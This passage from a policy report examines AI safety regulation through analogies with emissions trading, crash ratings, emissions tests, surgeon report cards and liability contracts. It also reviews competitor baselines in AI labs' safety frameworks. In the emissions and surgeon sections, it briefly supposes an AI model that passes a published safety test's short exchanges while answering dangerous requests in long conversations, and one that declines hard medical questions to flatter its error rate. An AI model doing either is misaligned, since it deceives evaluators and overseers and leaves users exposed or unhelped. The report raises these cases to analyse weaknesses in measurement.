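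The auction raised average spending on compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15% under the valuations that Bornstein and colleagues assumed. These results come from a model, and no company or regulator took part. The model also assumes that a higher score always costs more. To support this assumption, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to identify gender from photographs of faces. Raising the share of minority faces in the training data from 5% to 50% cut a measure of unequal error rates from 22.6 to 9.4. This supports the assumption for one kind of fairness and one way of spending money to improve it.

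One advantage of the auction over a credit scheme is that firms can't buy each other's scores, so every approved model has to reach the minimum itself. But the regulator must reduce safety to one number. If it adds up several measures, a gain in privacy can cancel out a loss in accuracy within a single model. The auction also rewards whatever raises the score, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of the two tasks predicts that firms will neglect harms the score leaves out.

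Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a cap-and-trade system for efficiency that does not cover safety. Each year a government would give AI companies free allowances for the power they use to run their models, and efficient companies could sell the allowances they did not need. The allowances would be free because companies might otherwise move to countries without the scheme, which Bornstein and Bedi call "AI leakage".

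They also offer a proof that the scheme reduces computation. A company running x computations pays a for each one and loses 1/xᵏ in performance, which shrinks as x grows. It does best at x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If each computation also uses up an allowance the company could have sold for b, the best x is (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, computation falls from 10 units to 5.

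The proof treats each company's allowance as fixed, whereas the proposal calculates it as

allowance = output × benchmark × adjustment factor

with computation as the output and power per computation as the benchmark. A company that runs more computations therefore receives more allowances. If each extra computation earns exactly the allowance needed to cover it, its cost to the company is just a again, and the company goes back to 10 units. It still gains by using less power for each computation, but total power use has no firm limit. Updating the allowances with a delay, as the EU does for carbon, would weaken this effect without removing it. An AI safety scheme with a benchmark of harm per request would have the same weakness, since total harm could grow with the number of requests while every company met the benchmark.

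Bornstein and Bedi also review other market-based ideas, including insurance, certification in exchange for legal protection, and a deposit that developers would get back if their models caused no safety problems. None of these involves trading certified safety. No market in AI safety credits appears to exist, although a review focused on efficiency could have missed a small one.

### Harms that cannot be netted

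Carbon trading relies on the fact that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Few AI harms are interchangeable in this way. Suppose the units in the forest table were expected injuries and one AI provider sold 100 credits to another. The seller's users would suffer 40 fewer injuries, people elsewhere 20 more, and the buyer's users 100 more. Even if every credit were genuine, so that the seller's users suffered 100 fewer injuries, the buyer's users would still suffer 100 more and get no benefit from the seller's improvement.

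Different kinds of harm are also hard to trade against each other. To let a provider offset missed drug allergies with fewer privacy leaks, someone would have to decide how many leaks equal one missed allergy, and the people at risk from each might disagree. Comparing expected values does not solve the problem when one of the harms is a catastrophe. Preventing 10,000 errors that cost £100 each saves £1 million, and removing a one-in-a-million chance of a £1 trillion disaster saves the same amount in expectation. But if a provider used credits from preventing the small errors to offset the risk of disaster, and the disaster happened, no seller of credits could pay for it.

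Deliberate misuse is an especially bad fit for credits because attackers can choose which model to use. If the seller improves its filters and every attacker switches to a less protected model, leakage is 100% and the credits represent no reduction in misuse. The buyer may then use those credits to weaken its own filters.

The uncovered risk would fall mainly on the buyer's downstream users and on third parties. A hospital choosing a model might know that the provider was compliant but not that it had complied by buying credits. The seller would already have been paid, and unless a contract or a court made the buyer or seller cover the losses, people who took no part in the trade would bear them.

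### Using a competitor's risk as the baseline

An AI company can also gain room to take more risk without buying a credit, by measuring its own risk against a competitor's. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk under some baseline, such as a world without AI or the models available in 2023. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the London research nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), looks at companies that use their competitors' models as the baseline. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six referred to such comparisons, some more explicitly than others.

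OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had the most detailed conditions. OpenAI could lower its requirements if another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI also promised to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. Its reason for allowing the change was that a competitor's unsafe model limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve.

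Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar clause in its May 2025 policy. The company said it might lower its safeguards in such a case "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act, but it did not promise to stay safer than the competitor.

Google DeepMind wrote that it might adjust its security levels if a model was no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. Meta counted a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not happen "without this particular model". Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with other available tools, which could include competitors' models.

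These companies have a reasonable point, because blocking requests costs money and may prevent very little harm if anyone can already download an equally capable model without safeguards. Williams and colleagues accept this logic but doubt that a company can tell when it applies. The company would have to know that the other model is as dangerous as its own and has weaker safeguards, and that weakening its own to match would not add to total risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. A competitor's model is even harder to judge because its safeguards may be secret.

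### When total risk rises

For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify conditions under which lowering safeguards to a competitor's level would leave total risk unchanged: attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing extra from using both models together. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, but only 40 know about the unprotected model and can run it. If a better-known company drops its safeguards because help is "already available", the other 60 may get help too.

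The argument is weaker for accidents, because harm depends on how many people use a poorly protected model. If one chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second that starts doing the same puts its own users at risk too. Loss of control over an AI system is similar. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each have a 1% chance of causing such an event, which together make it about twice as likely as one model would. With ten independent models, the probability would be about 9.6%, and higher if the models could help one another.

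Competitor baselines can also let a risk go uncounted by every company. Suppose two companies each offer an unprotected model. Either model gives a terrorist a 10% chance of success, and having both doesn't increase that chance. Each company can correctly report that its marginal risk is zero, given the other model, but the total risk is 10%. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who was exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two would have caused the worker's disease. Each mine's owner could say that protecting the worker would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

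The baseline can also move over time. Williams and colleagues describe a race to the bottom, in which one careless developer gives the others a reason to relax, and a slower process in which each company accepts a small increase in risk. If ten companies each raised total risk by 5% in turn, it would end up 63% higher. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far its own protections can fall, but that limit drops whenever the other developer becomes less careful. By contrast, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so the baseline comes from good practice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow a company to consider open models when deciding how securely to guard its own model. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a company may use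 the same comparison to justify weakening its other safeguards.

This analysis concerns what could happen, and the brief reports no case of a company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses.

### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic has since replaced its clause with a broader approach. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A February 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

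The version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Its commitments for "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress, depend on its competitors:

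- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.

Neither commitment applies if even one close competitor has weak protections, which is when a competitor baseline matters most. Anthropic writes that it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. In a critical blog post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads the rewrite as ending the commitment to hold back potentially unsafe models if someone else has released one first. That fairly describes what Anthropic has stopped promising, but it leaves out the new disclosure rules. Anthropic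 must report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If it considers the industry's risk high and relies partly on a comparison with competitors, it must also publish what it knows about their models and how this affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the report.

These rules make it easier to see which baseline Anthropic has used, but they do not make the baseline correct. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own risks are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Whether those risks are unavoidable depends partly on Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), by the company's chief executive, argues that competitors often copy Anthropic's responsible practices to attract staff and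 customers. If he is right, more care by Anthropic would reduce some of the risk from competitors, and that part does not belong in a baseline of what would have happened anyway. The baseline is more defensible if he is wrong, but then the company's example does less good than he claims. His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting, so the size of the effect is unknown.

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So a company can hold back even when not all its competitors have agreed to. But Amodei presents Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary, and he wants legislation to slow the most advanced AI development. Downstream users cannot count on a voluntary pause as they could on a safety floor that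 applied whatever competitors did.

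## What happened when product tests left out some of the people at risk?

Product tests leave things out too, though they look harder to satisfy on paper than capital rules or credit schemes because somebody actually crashes the car, samples the exhaust or counts the deaths. Until 2026, American crash ratings did not score how gently cars struck pedestrians. Laboratory emissions tests simulated driving that seldom happens on a road. When New York began publishing death rates for heart surgery, it counted only patients whom surgeons had agreed to operate on.

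### Crash ratings and the people outside the car

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has run a rating programme for new cars since 1978. Carmakers are keen to earn its top score of five stars because many buyers take it into account, according to Reuters' *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests* (2026). The rating covers how well a car protects its own occupants in frontal, side and rollover crashes.

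A heavier vehicle also protects its own occupants while increasing the danger to the people it hits. Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, measured this using police reports of two-vehicle crashes in eight American states between 1989 and 2005, covering 4.8 million vehicles. They used each vehicle's identification number to find its weight, and controlled for the road, the weather, the city, seat belts and the age and sex of the drivers. An extra 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) on one vehicle raised the chance of a death in the other by 0.11 percentage points, or 47%.

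Anderson and Auffhammer found that a crash between two heavy vehicles was no deadlier than one between two light ones. This is evidence against the explanation that people who buy heavy vehicles drive more dangerously.

In a version of the analysis without the allowance for cities, the extra 1,000 pounds cut the chance of a death in the heavier vehicle by 0.10 percentage points and raised it in the other vehicle by the same amount, so the risk shifted between vehicles but the total stayed the same. Each buyer has a good reason to pay for more weight, but if they all do, the roads are no safer and everyone has bought a more expensive car that burns more fuel. In the journal version, Anderson and Auffhammer (2013) estimate that American drivers impose costs of $136 billion a year on one another in this way.

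Drivers of heavier vehicles legally bear little of that cost, because they are liable only for negligence and seldom have enough money to pay for a death. When Anderson and Auffhammer wrote, the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $5.8 million, and 44 states set drivers' minimum insurance at $25,000 or less per injured person.

More recent figures suggest that the total does change, in a direction that depends on the vehicle. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, estimated the effect of adding 500 pounds to vehicles on either side of the 4,000-pound average. Carrier Management (2025) reported the results, in deaths per million vehicles registered for a year:

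| 500 pounds added to | Deaths of its own drivers | Deaths in the cars it hits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car below average weight | −17 | +1 | −16 |
| A pickup above average weight | −1 | +7 | +6 |

Adding weight to a small car therefore mostly reduces risk, while adding it to a large pickup shifts risk onto others and raises the total. Buying an even heavier pickup makes its owner almost no safer.

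*Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022* reports that the rate at which SUVs over 5,000 pounds kill people in the cars they hit has fallen from 1.9 to 1.2 times the rate for other cars. The IIHS researchers think better vehicle design contributed. Harm to people left out of a test can therefore fall as well as rise, and Anderson and Auffhammer's estimate, which is based on an older fleet, may overstate the danger today.

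These studies show that risk shifted from one road user to another, but not that crash ratings caused the shift. Anderson and Auffhammer link the weight of American vehicles mainly to petrol prices and fuel-economy rules. Average weight fell from 4,060 pounds in 1975 to 3,228 in 1980, when fuel was becoming expensive, and was back at its 1975 level by 2005. Neither they nor the IIHS tested whether carmakers added weight to improve their crash ratings. The ratings may have contributed only by giving carmakers no reason to protect anyone other than their own vehicles' occupants.

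### Pedestrians in the ratings by 2026

European ratings included pedestrians much earlier. From 2009 to 2025, Euro NCAP, Europe's main crash-rating body, based its stars on four categories, one of which was the protection of vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*. Euro NCAP (2025) then reorganised the rating into four stages (safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety), with a minimum score for each.

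Pedestrians and cyclists now count in two of the stages. A car earns marks under crash avoidance for braking before it hits them, and under crash protection for injuring them less if it does. Euro NCAP's July 2026 rules base 20 of the 100 crash protection points on injuries to people outside the car (Euro NCAP, 2026). If only the total for the stage has to pass, a carmaker could make up for a hard bonnet with good airbags. Euro NCAP's separate rating for commercial vehicles, such as vans, is stricter in this respect. Pedestrians and cyclists account for 50 of the 100 points, and another 20 are for compatibility, meaning how the vehicle's front behaves in a collision with a different kind of vehicle.

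In 2022, pedestrian deaths in the United States reached their highest level since 1981. In 2024, NHTSA decided to add a test of how badly a car injures a pedestrian. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice Crashworthiness Pedestrian Protection* (2024) explains that the agency had proposed to use most of Euro NCAP's methods, which simulate a car hitting a person from the side at 40 km/h, but to start with a pass mark instead of a graded score. The agency planned to begin with 2026 models. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that it postponed the change by a year after carmakers complained that it had not published the test procedures.

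NHTSA published the first results on 18 September 2026 in *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, and 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed. A yellow box on each model's ratings page shows buyers whether it passed, failed, is awaiting a result or was not submitted by its maker. A pass mark gives carmakers no reason to exceed it, a weakness that Bornstein and colleagues tried to fix with their auction for AI models.

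NHTSA has also added a test of automatic braking for pedestrians. A car that passes gets a checkmark on the agency's website, but its star rating doesn't change, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*. Buyers may no longer learn much from the stars, which the National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* calls "a mere participation trophy" because nearly all manufacturers earn four or five. The IIHS goes further than NHTSA by requiring at least an acceptable result in its pedestrian braking test for either of its 2026 awards (IIHS, 2026).

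None of NHTSA's additions measures the harm a vehicle does to people in a lighter car, who were the victims in Anderson and Auffhammer's study.

The AI counterpart would be a safety score for a recruitment tool that counted harm to the employer using it but not to the applicants it screened. Nobody could study those applicants the way Anderson and Auffhammer studied crashes. Police write a report on every serious collision between vehicles, and researchers can look up each vehicle's weight from its identification number, but a rejected applicant may never learn that a model was involved.

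### Emissions tests that did not match the road

Regulators traditionally measure a new car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers at a fixed pattern of speeds. The fixed pattern makes results comparable, and carmakers also know in advance which conditions will be tested.

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by fitting diesel cars with software that recognised when a car was being tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of this in September 2015. The pollution controls worked fully in the laboratory, but the software weakened them on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had software of this kind. Engineers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving some of the cars with measuring equipment on board.

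Carmakers can also exploit a test without such software, for example by preparing the test car so that it rolls more easily than the cars customers drive. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) found that gaming of carbon dioxide ratings in the European Union had increased dramatically. Buyers do not necessarily lose from this gaming. They pay for fuel savings that they never get, but gaming is cheaper than building an efficient engine, and competition can force carmakers to pass the saving on to them.

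Suppose a strict new standard requires carmakers to cut emissions. To use invented figures, a better engine adds £1,000 to the price of a car and saves its owner £600 in fuel. Gaming the test adds £100 to the price and saves no fuel.

| Per car, compared with no standard | Better engine | Gamed test |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the price | −£1,000 | −£100 |
| Fuel saved | +£600 | £0 |
| Effect on the buyer | −£400 | −£100 |
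| Benefit to everyone else from lower emissions | +£500 | £0 |
| Total | +£100 | −£100 |

The buyer of a car built to game the test ends up £300 better off than with the better engine, despite missing out on the £600 they expected to save on fuel. Everyone else is £500 worse off. The buyer's gain depends on the price. If the carmaker games the test and still charges the extra £1,000, it keeps £900 and the buyer is £600 worse off than with the better engine.

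A false rating can also harm buyers by steering them to the wrong car. Someone who drives long distances might otherwise have chosen a model that really was efficient. In simulations of the European market, Reynaert and Sallee found that under many of their assumptions this loss was about a tenth of the gain from lower prices, so buyers came out ahead. They also calculated that a single firm with honest rivals can earn roughly three times as much from gaming when there is a policy to game. The rivals then have to compete with a firm whose costs are lower.

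The gains to buyers come from a simulated market, so they are less certain than the finding that gaming increased. They also concern carbon ratings and cannot simply be applied to Volkswagen, because nitrogen oxides do not show up in a fuel bill and most of the people who breathe them did not buy the car. Still, the result is a warning against relying on customers to police a test, since they may have little reason to complain. In the example, the whole loss falls on third parties.

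The size of that loss depends on the baseline. Each gamed car cost everyone else £500 more than the car the standard was supposed to produce, but no more than a car sold before the standard, so a carmaker could truthfully say that its new model was no dirtier than its old one. When a firm claims to have met a legal standard, the right baseline is the car the standard was supposed to produce, because the public was relying on the standard.

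An AI model would resemble these cars if it refused dangerous requests in a published test's short exchanges but answered them in long conversations with customers. Checking would be harder than it was for the engineers in West Virginia. The law limits nitrogen oxides in grams per kilometre or mile, and an instrument can measure them on any road. Harmful advice has no such unit, and much of it is given in private conversations that outsiders can't sample.

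### Surgeons' report cards

A test can also give the wrong result because the firm or person being tested chooses which cases to take. In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added death rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. People called these lists report cards.

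Both states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse. But a surgeon who has examined a patient knows things that the state's database doesn't record. Two patients may both have diabetes on their records when only one has a severe form.

Suppose 1,000 patients look alike in the database, but surgeons can see that 200 of them are much sicker. Surgery kills 2% of the healthier patients and 10% of the sicker ones. Without surgery, 20% of the sicker ones die.

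| | Surgeons accept everyone | Surgeons turn away the sicker 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among healthier patients | 16 | 16 |
| Deaths among sicker patients | 20 | 40 |
| All deaths | 36 | 56 |
| Published death rate | 3.6% | 2.0% |

Surgeons have other reasons for caution. Many perform too few operations for luck to even out, so a couple of unexpected deaths can put a good surgeon at the bottom of the list. A weak surgeon can go unnoticed by taking easy cases, where skill makes less difference. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

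To find out what happened to patients, Dranove and colleagues needed a group that surgeons could not choose. They used people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, which is an emergency, whereas most bypass operations are planned. Their data covered about 1.8 million people, almost all such patients from 1987 to 1994 in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. They compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the change in other states over the same years. They measured how ill patients already were by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year.

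Between 1990 and 1994, that cost fell by 7% for bypass patients in the two states and hardly changed elsewhere. Among heart attack patients, it rose by similar amounts everywhere (8.5% and 9.4%). So surgeons in the two states were operating on healthier patients, although the states' populations had not become healthier.

Heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass within a year, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on a base of 13.1%, but all of the increase went to healthier patients, those who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients, who had been, received fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery with a balloon instead of operating. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by more than 2 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and they had more second heart attacks. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when New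 York's report cards took effect, but the increase was not statistically significant under the other. Healthier patients did slightly better, with 0.2 points fewer readmitted for heart failure. Hospital spending increased for both groups.

Earlier studies of New York had found that the report cards greatly improved care. Dranove and colleagues reproduced that result in their own data when they looked only at people who had the operation, whose death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. They attribute the fall to which patients were chosen for surgery. Of the product tests covered here, this one gives the best evidence that the same cause improved a measure and increased harm to people the measure left out.

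The study's measure of illness, the cost of earlier hospital care, is crude because about 70% of the heart attack patients had received no such care. Only two states were publishing, so something else that changed there could have affected the results, although the harm to sicker patients also appeared in a comparison with three neighbouring states. Dranove and colleagues did not observe surgeons turning anyone away, and they think hospitals may have become more cautious about all invasive treatment of very sick people.

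The report cards did some good even in this study. Teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a stand-in for high quality, began to treat a larger share of the sickest patients. They also cite earlier research in which poorly rated hospitals changed how they worked and highly rated ones attracted more patients. Their data end at most four years after publication began, and they accept that long-run benefits could be large, as weak surgeons stop performing the operation and others improve. According to a blog post, Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores on Health Care Quality* (2012), a later study by Chen and Meinecke found both patient selection and improved quality when report cards were public. If both effects are real, the balance between them may change over time, so the early losses to sicker patients do not settle whether publication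 was a mistake.

Whom a report card counts may matter more than whether it is published. California and Wisconsin reported deaths among everyone with a given illness, including patients who never had an operation, so a surgeon could not improve the figures just by refusing a patient. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence of patient selection in those states, and returns to hospital with heart failure fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards. However, they had not expected the two schemes to have much effect, because the schemes used less detailed medical records.

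An AI provider could copy the surgeons by having its model decline difficult medical questions and publishing the error rate for the ones it answered. Medicare recorded later hospital stays and deaths, so Dranove and colleagues could follow the patients who had no operation. But when a chatbot declines to answer someone, there is usually no record of whether they saw a doctor, asked a worse model or did nothing.

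## Who carries the risk after an AI system has passed its tests?

A model can pass every safety test its provider runs and still contribute to an injury. Who pays for the injury depends on the contracts between the firms that supplied the software and on the limits the law places on those contracts.

Suppose the medical software from the start of this report leaves a penicillin allergy out of a note. The doctor signs the note, a colleague later prescribes penicillin, and the patient suffers a loss of £500,000. The software company pays the provider £60,000 a year for the model, and the clinic pays the software company £5,000 a year for the product. These figures are invented.

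### The contracts behind one missing allergy

The first contract is between the provider and the software company. Anthropic's current *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, include a warranty disclaimer. Anthropic supplies its models and their outputs "as is" and does not promise that outputs are accurate or complete, so a missing allergy is not in itself a breach of contract. The customer must judge whether the outputs suit its purpose and where a person should review them, and must warn its own users to check any facts.

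Anthropic's terms then cap what either side can recover from the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which is £60,000 here. The cap covers negligence too, as far as the law allows. The terms also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits.

The second contract is between the software company and the clinic. If it has the same kind of cap, the clinic can recover at most £5,000. Real deployers' terms vary. For example, Linear (2026), a software firm whose product includes AI features, caps what it and its customers owe each other but lifts the cap for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and fraud.

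The patient has signed neither contract and can sue the clinic for negligence. If the patient wins, the clinic pays £500,000 and recovers no more than £5,000 from the software company. The software company has then lost at most £5,000, so it cannot claim more than that from the provider. It may get nothing, because the provider never promised a complete note.

| Who bears the £500,000 | Patient wins against the clinic | Patient cannot prove negligence |
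|---|---|---|
| Patient | £0 | £500,000 |
| Clinic or its insurer | At least £495,000 | £0 |
| Software company and provider together | At most £5,000 | £0 |

The smallest liability cap in the chain limits how much of the loss can be passed back to the provider. In the worked example at the start of this report, each harmful hallucination cost the provider £2,000. Under terms like these, the provider might pay that much only if the patient sued it directly.

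The patient could sue Anthropic directly because the cap binds only Anthropic's customers, and the patient is not one. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) says that American tort law, the law of wrongful injury, almost certainly already applies to AI developers for at least some harms, and that claimants have good reason to sue whichever party has the most money. If such a claim succeeded, the contracts would only have appeared to transfer the risk, as the banks' conduits did.

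Anthropic might still recover the money through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's costs when an outsider sues it. Its customers must cover claims "related to" the inputs that they or their users supply, and the liability cap does not apply to this duty. The recording or transcript of a consultation is an input, so on a broad reading the software company could owe Anthropic the whole £500,000. Anthropic loses this protection to the extent that a claim arises from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract. Ordinary carelessness is not on that list. An arbitrator might read the clause more narrowly, perhaps as covering only complaints about the data itself.

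The clinic's own insurance matters far more to it than any of these caps. If its policy covers the claim, the insurer pays most of the £495,000. If the policy excludes harm involving AI, the clinic pays, and the patient receives less than they are owed if the clinic can't pay in full. Insurers have withdrawn from uncertain risks before. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to find or afford insurance because nobody could predict what courts would award.

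### What providers have offered since 2023

AI companies' business terms used to be harsher. Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their services "as is" and excluded most kinds of damages, and at least four capped their liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid. Anthropic's terms went furthest, requiring businesses that built on its models to indemnify it against essentially any claim connected with their access, even if they had followed its terms.

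The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, was arguing against a proposal to put the EU AI Act's duties only on the last firm in the chain. Supporters expected this to put pressure on providers too, because a small firm with legal duties would buy only from providers that guaranteed their models. The institute found no provider offering such a guarantee.

Since then, providers have taken on some of the risk of intellectual property claims. Anthropic now defends paying customers against third parties who allege that the model's training data or outputs infringe their intellectual property, and pays if the claim succeeds. Companies such as IBM and Google already offered similar protection, but users of free versions generally get none, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic joins the party offers copyright shield to enterprise AI customers*. Anthropic has also narrowed the indemnity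 that its customers owe in return.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, contain a similar promise with six exceptions. For example, a customer loses the protection if it switched off or ignored OpenAI's filters or safety features, or combined the output with another company's products. Anthropic also excludes claims to the extent that they arise from such combinations. This exception could matter a great deal to deployers, whose business is to build a model into something else.

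Commercial pressure did influence the providers, which counts against the institute's more pessimistic reading. But the resulting protection covers claims by copyright owners, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published terms extend the indemnity to injured patients. Neither company ties its liability to a safety score. If a clinic or software company chose a model for its low hallucination rate, these terms don't guarantee the same rate in its own product.

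OpenAI's medical terms leave more of the risk with the customer. The company writes that its services are "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". It also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose users must always verify its information and must not rely primarily or solely on it when making decisions about a patient. Under the *Healthcare Addendum*, the customer alone is responsible for making sure an output is matched to the right patient.

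OpenAI makes users of its agents responsible for what the agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for supervising them as closely as the possible consequences require. In an agreement for business customers, it also makes the customer responsible for everything end users do through the customer's application.

### Terms for consumers

People who use a chatbot directly have no deployer between them and the provider. Loyal Agents, a project that wants companies to accept defined duties of loyalty and care towards users of AI agents, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood in April 2026. It sorted the terms by whether they expressly denied such duties, accepted some of them, did neither, or moved risk to the user without discussing duties.

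All four products fell into the last group, which Loyal Agents calls implicit risk allocation. Under these terms, the user bears the risk of relying on an answer, treating it as professional advice or acting on it. Paying for a subscription made no material difference. Google limited its liability to the greater of $200 or 12 months of fees, and xAI limited its own to $100 or the fees paid. xAI also prohibited using Grok for "high-stakes automated decisions" affecting matters such as safety or legal rights.

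The review classified the clauses' wording, so it does not show what a court would enforce. Consumer protection law in many places overrides some of these clauses, and families have sued over long chatbot conversations despite them. Loyal Agents also points out that a company selling an agent built on one of these models can promise its own customers more than the provider does. That company would then carry a risk it could not pass back to the provider.

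### Duties and liability in the European Union

European law sets some duties that a contract cannot simply reassign. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying one or by repurposing another AI system for a high-risk use. For example, a clinic would become a provider if it used a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet started to apply.

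The original provider must then help the new provider by supplying information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A deployer can therefore end up with a provider's duties but without the documents it needs to fulfil them, because of one sentence in the original provider's terms. This information gap is smaller if the deployer builds on a general-purpose model, because the Act separately requires the model's provider to describe the model's capabilities and limits to firms that build on it.

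A firm that retrains a general-purpose model can also become a model provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and limit the new provider's duties to its own modification. Few deployers will come near that threshold, although much less training can change how a model behaves. The guidelines also allow a model's maker to clearly exclude the EU market in its terms. If another firm still builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, that firm counts as the model's provider.

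The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit the compensation it owes an injured person. For products covered by the new rules, that person would have to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A court could presume the defect or the causal link if the technology made it excessively difficult to prove.

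The patient could claim from the software company, or from the provider as the maker of a defective component. If the software company paid the £500,000, the clinic would pay nothing. But the directive does not stop firms from capping what they owe each other. If Anthropic's cap held, the software company could recover at most £60,000 from the provider and would bear at least £440,000 itself. The directive moves the loss away from the clinic and the patient, but the contract may leave most of it with the software company rather than the provider.

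### Certification in California

In the United States, the main dispute has been over whether passing an audit should protect a company in court. California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill to give certified AI systems almost complete protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different version on 9 September 2026.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or audit | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|
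| March 2025 | A complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | Developers, deployers and end users |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took due care, unless the evidence shows otherwise | Developers |
| As signed | The audit is one piece of evidence | Nobody automatically |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives an example of how the bill's first version would have affected third parties. A company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family cannot sue either the company or the developer. Deployers would also have had a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might make their conduct look intentional.

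The April amendments would have moved risk differently, by helping only developers. An injured person might then have found it easier to sue the deployer, even for a fault that came with the model.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), a signed California law, instructs a state agency to set criteria for approving expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but does not require companies to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (Mondaq, 2026), a law firm briefing, calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favour.

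The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the first version, said courts could already do something close to this. They argued that a company could always cite its compliance with a good standard as evidence of care, and that a victim should be free to show that the standard was inadequate. The clause does not require the defendant to have commissioned the audit, so a deployer might also cite one that its provider paid for. A victim might cite problems that an audit found and the company did not fix.

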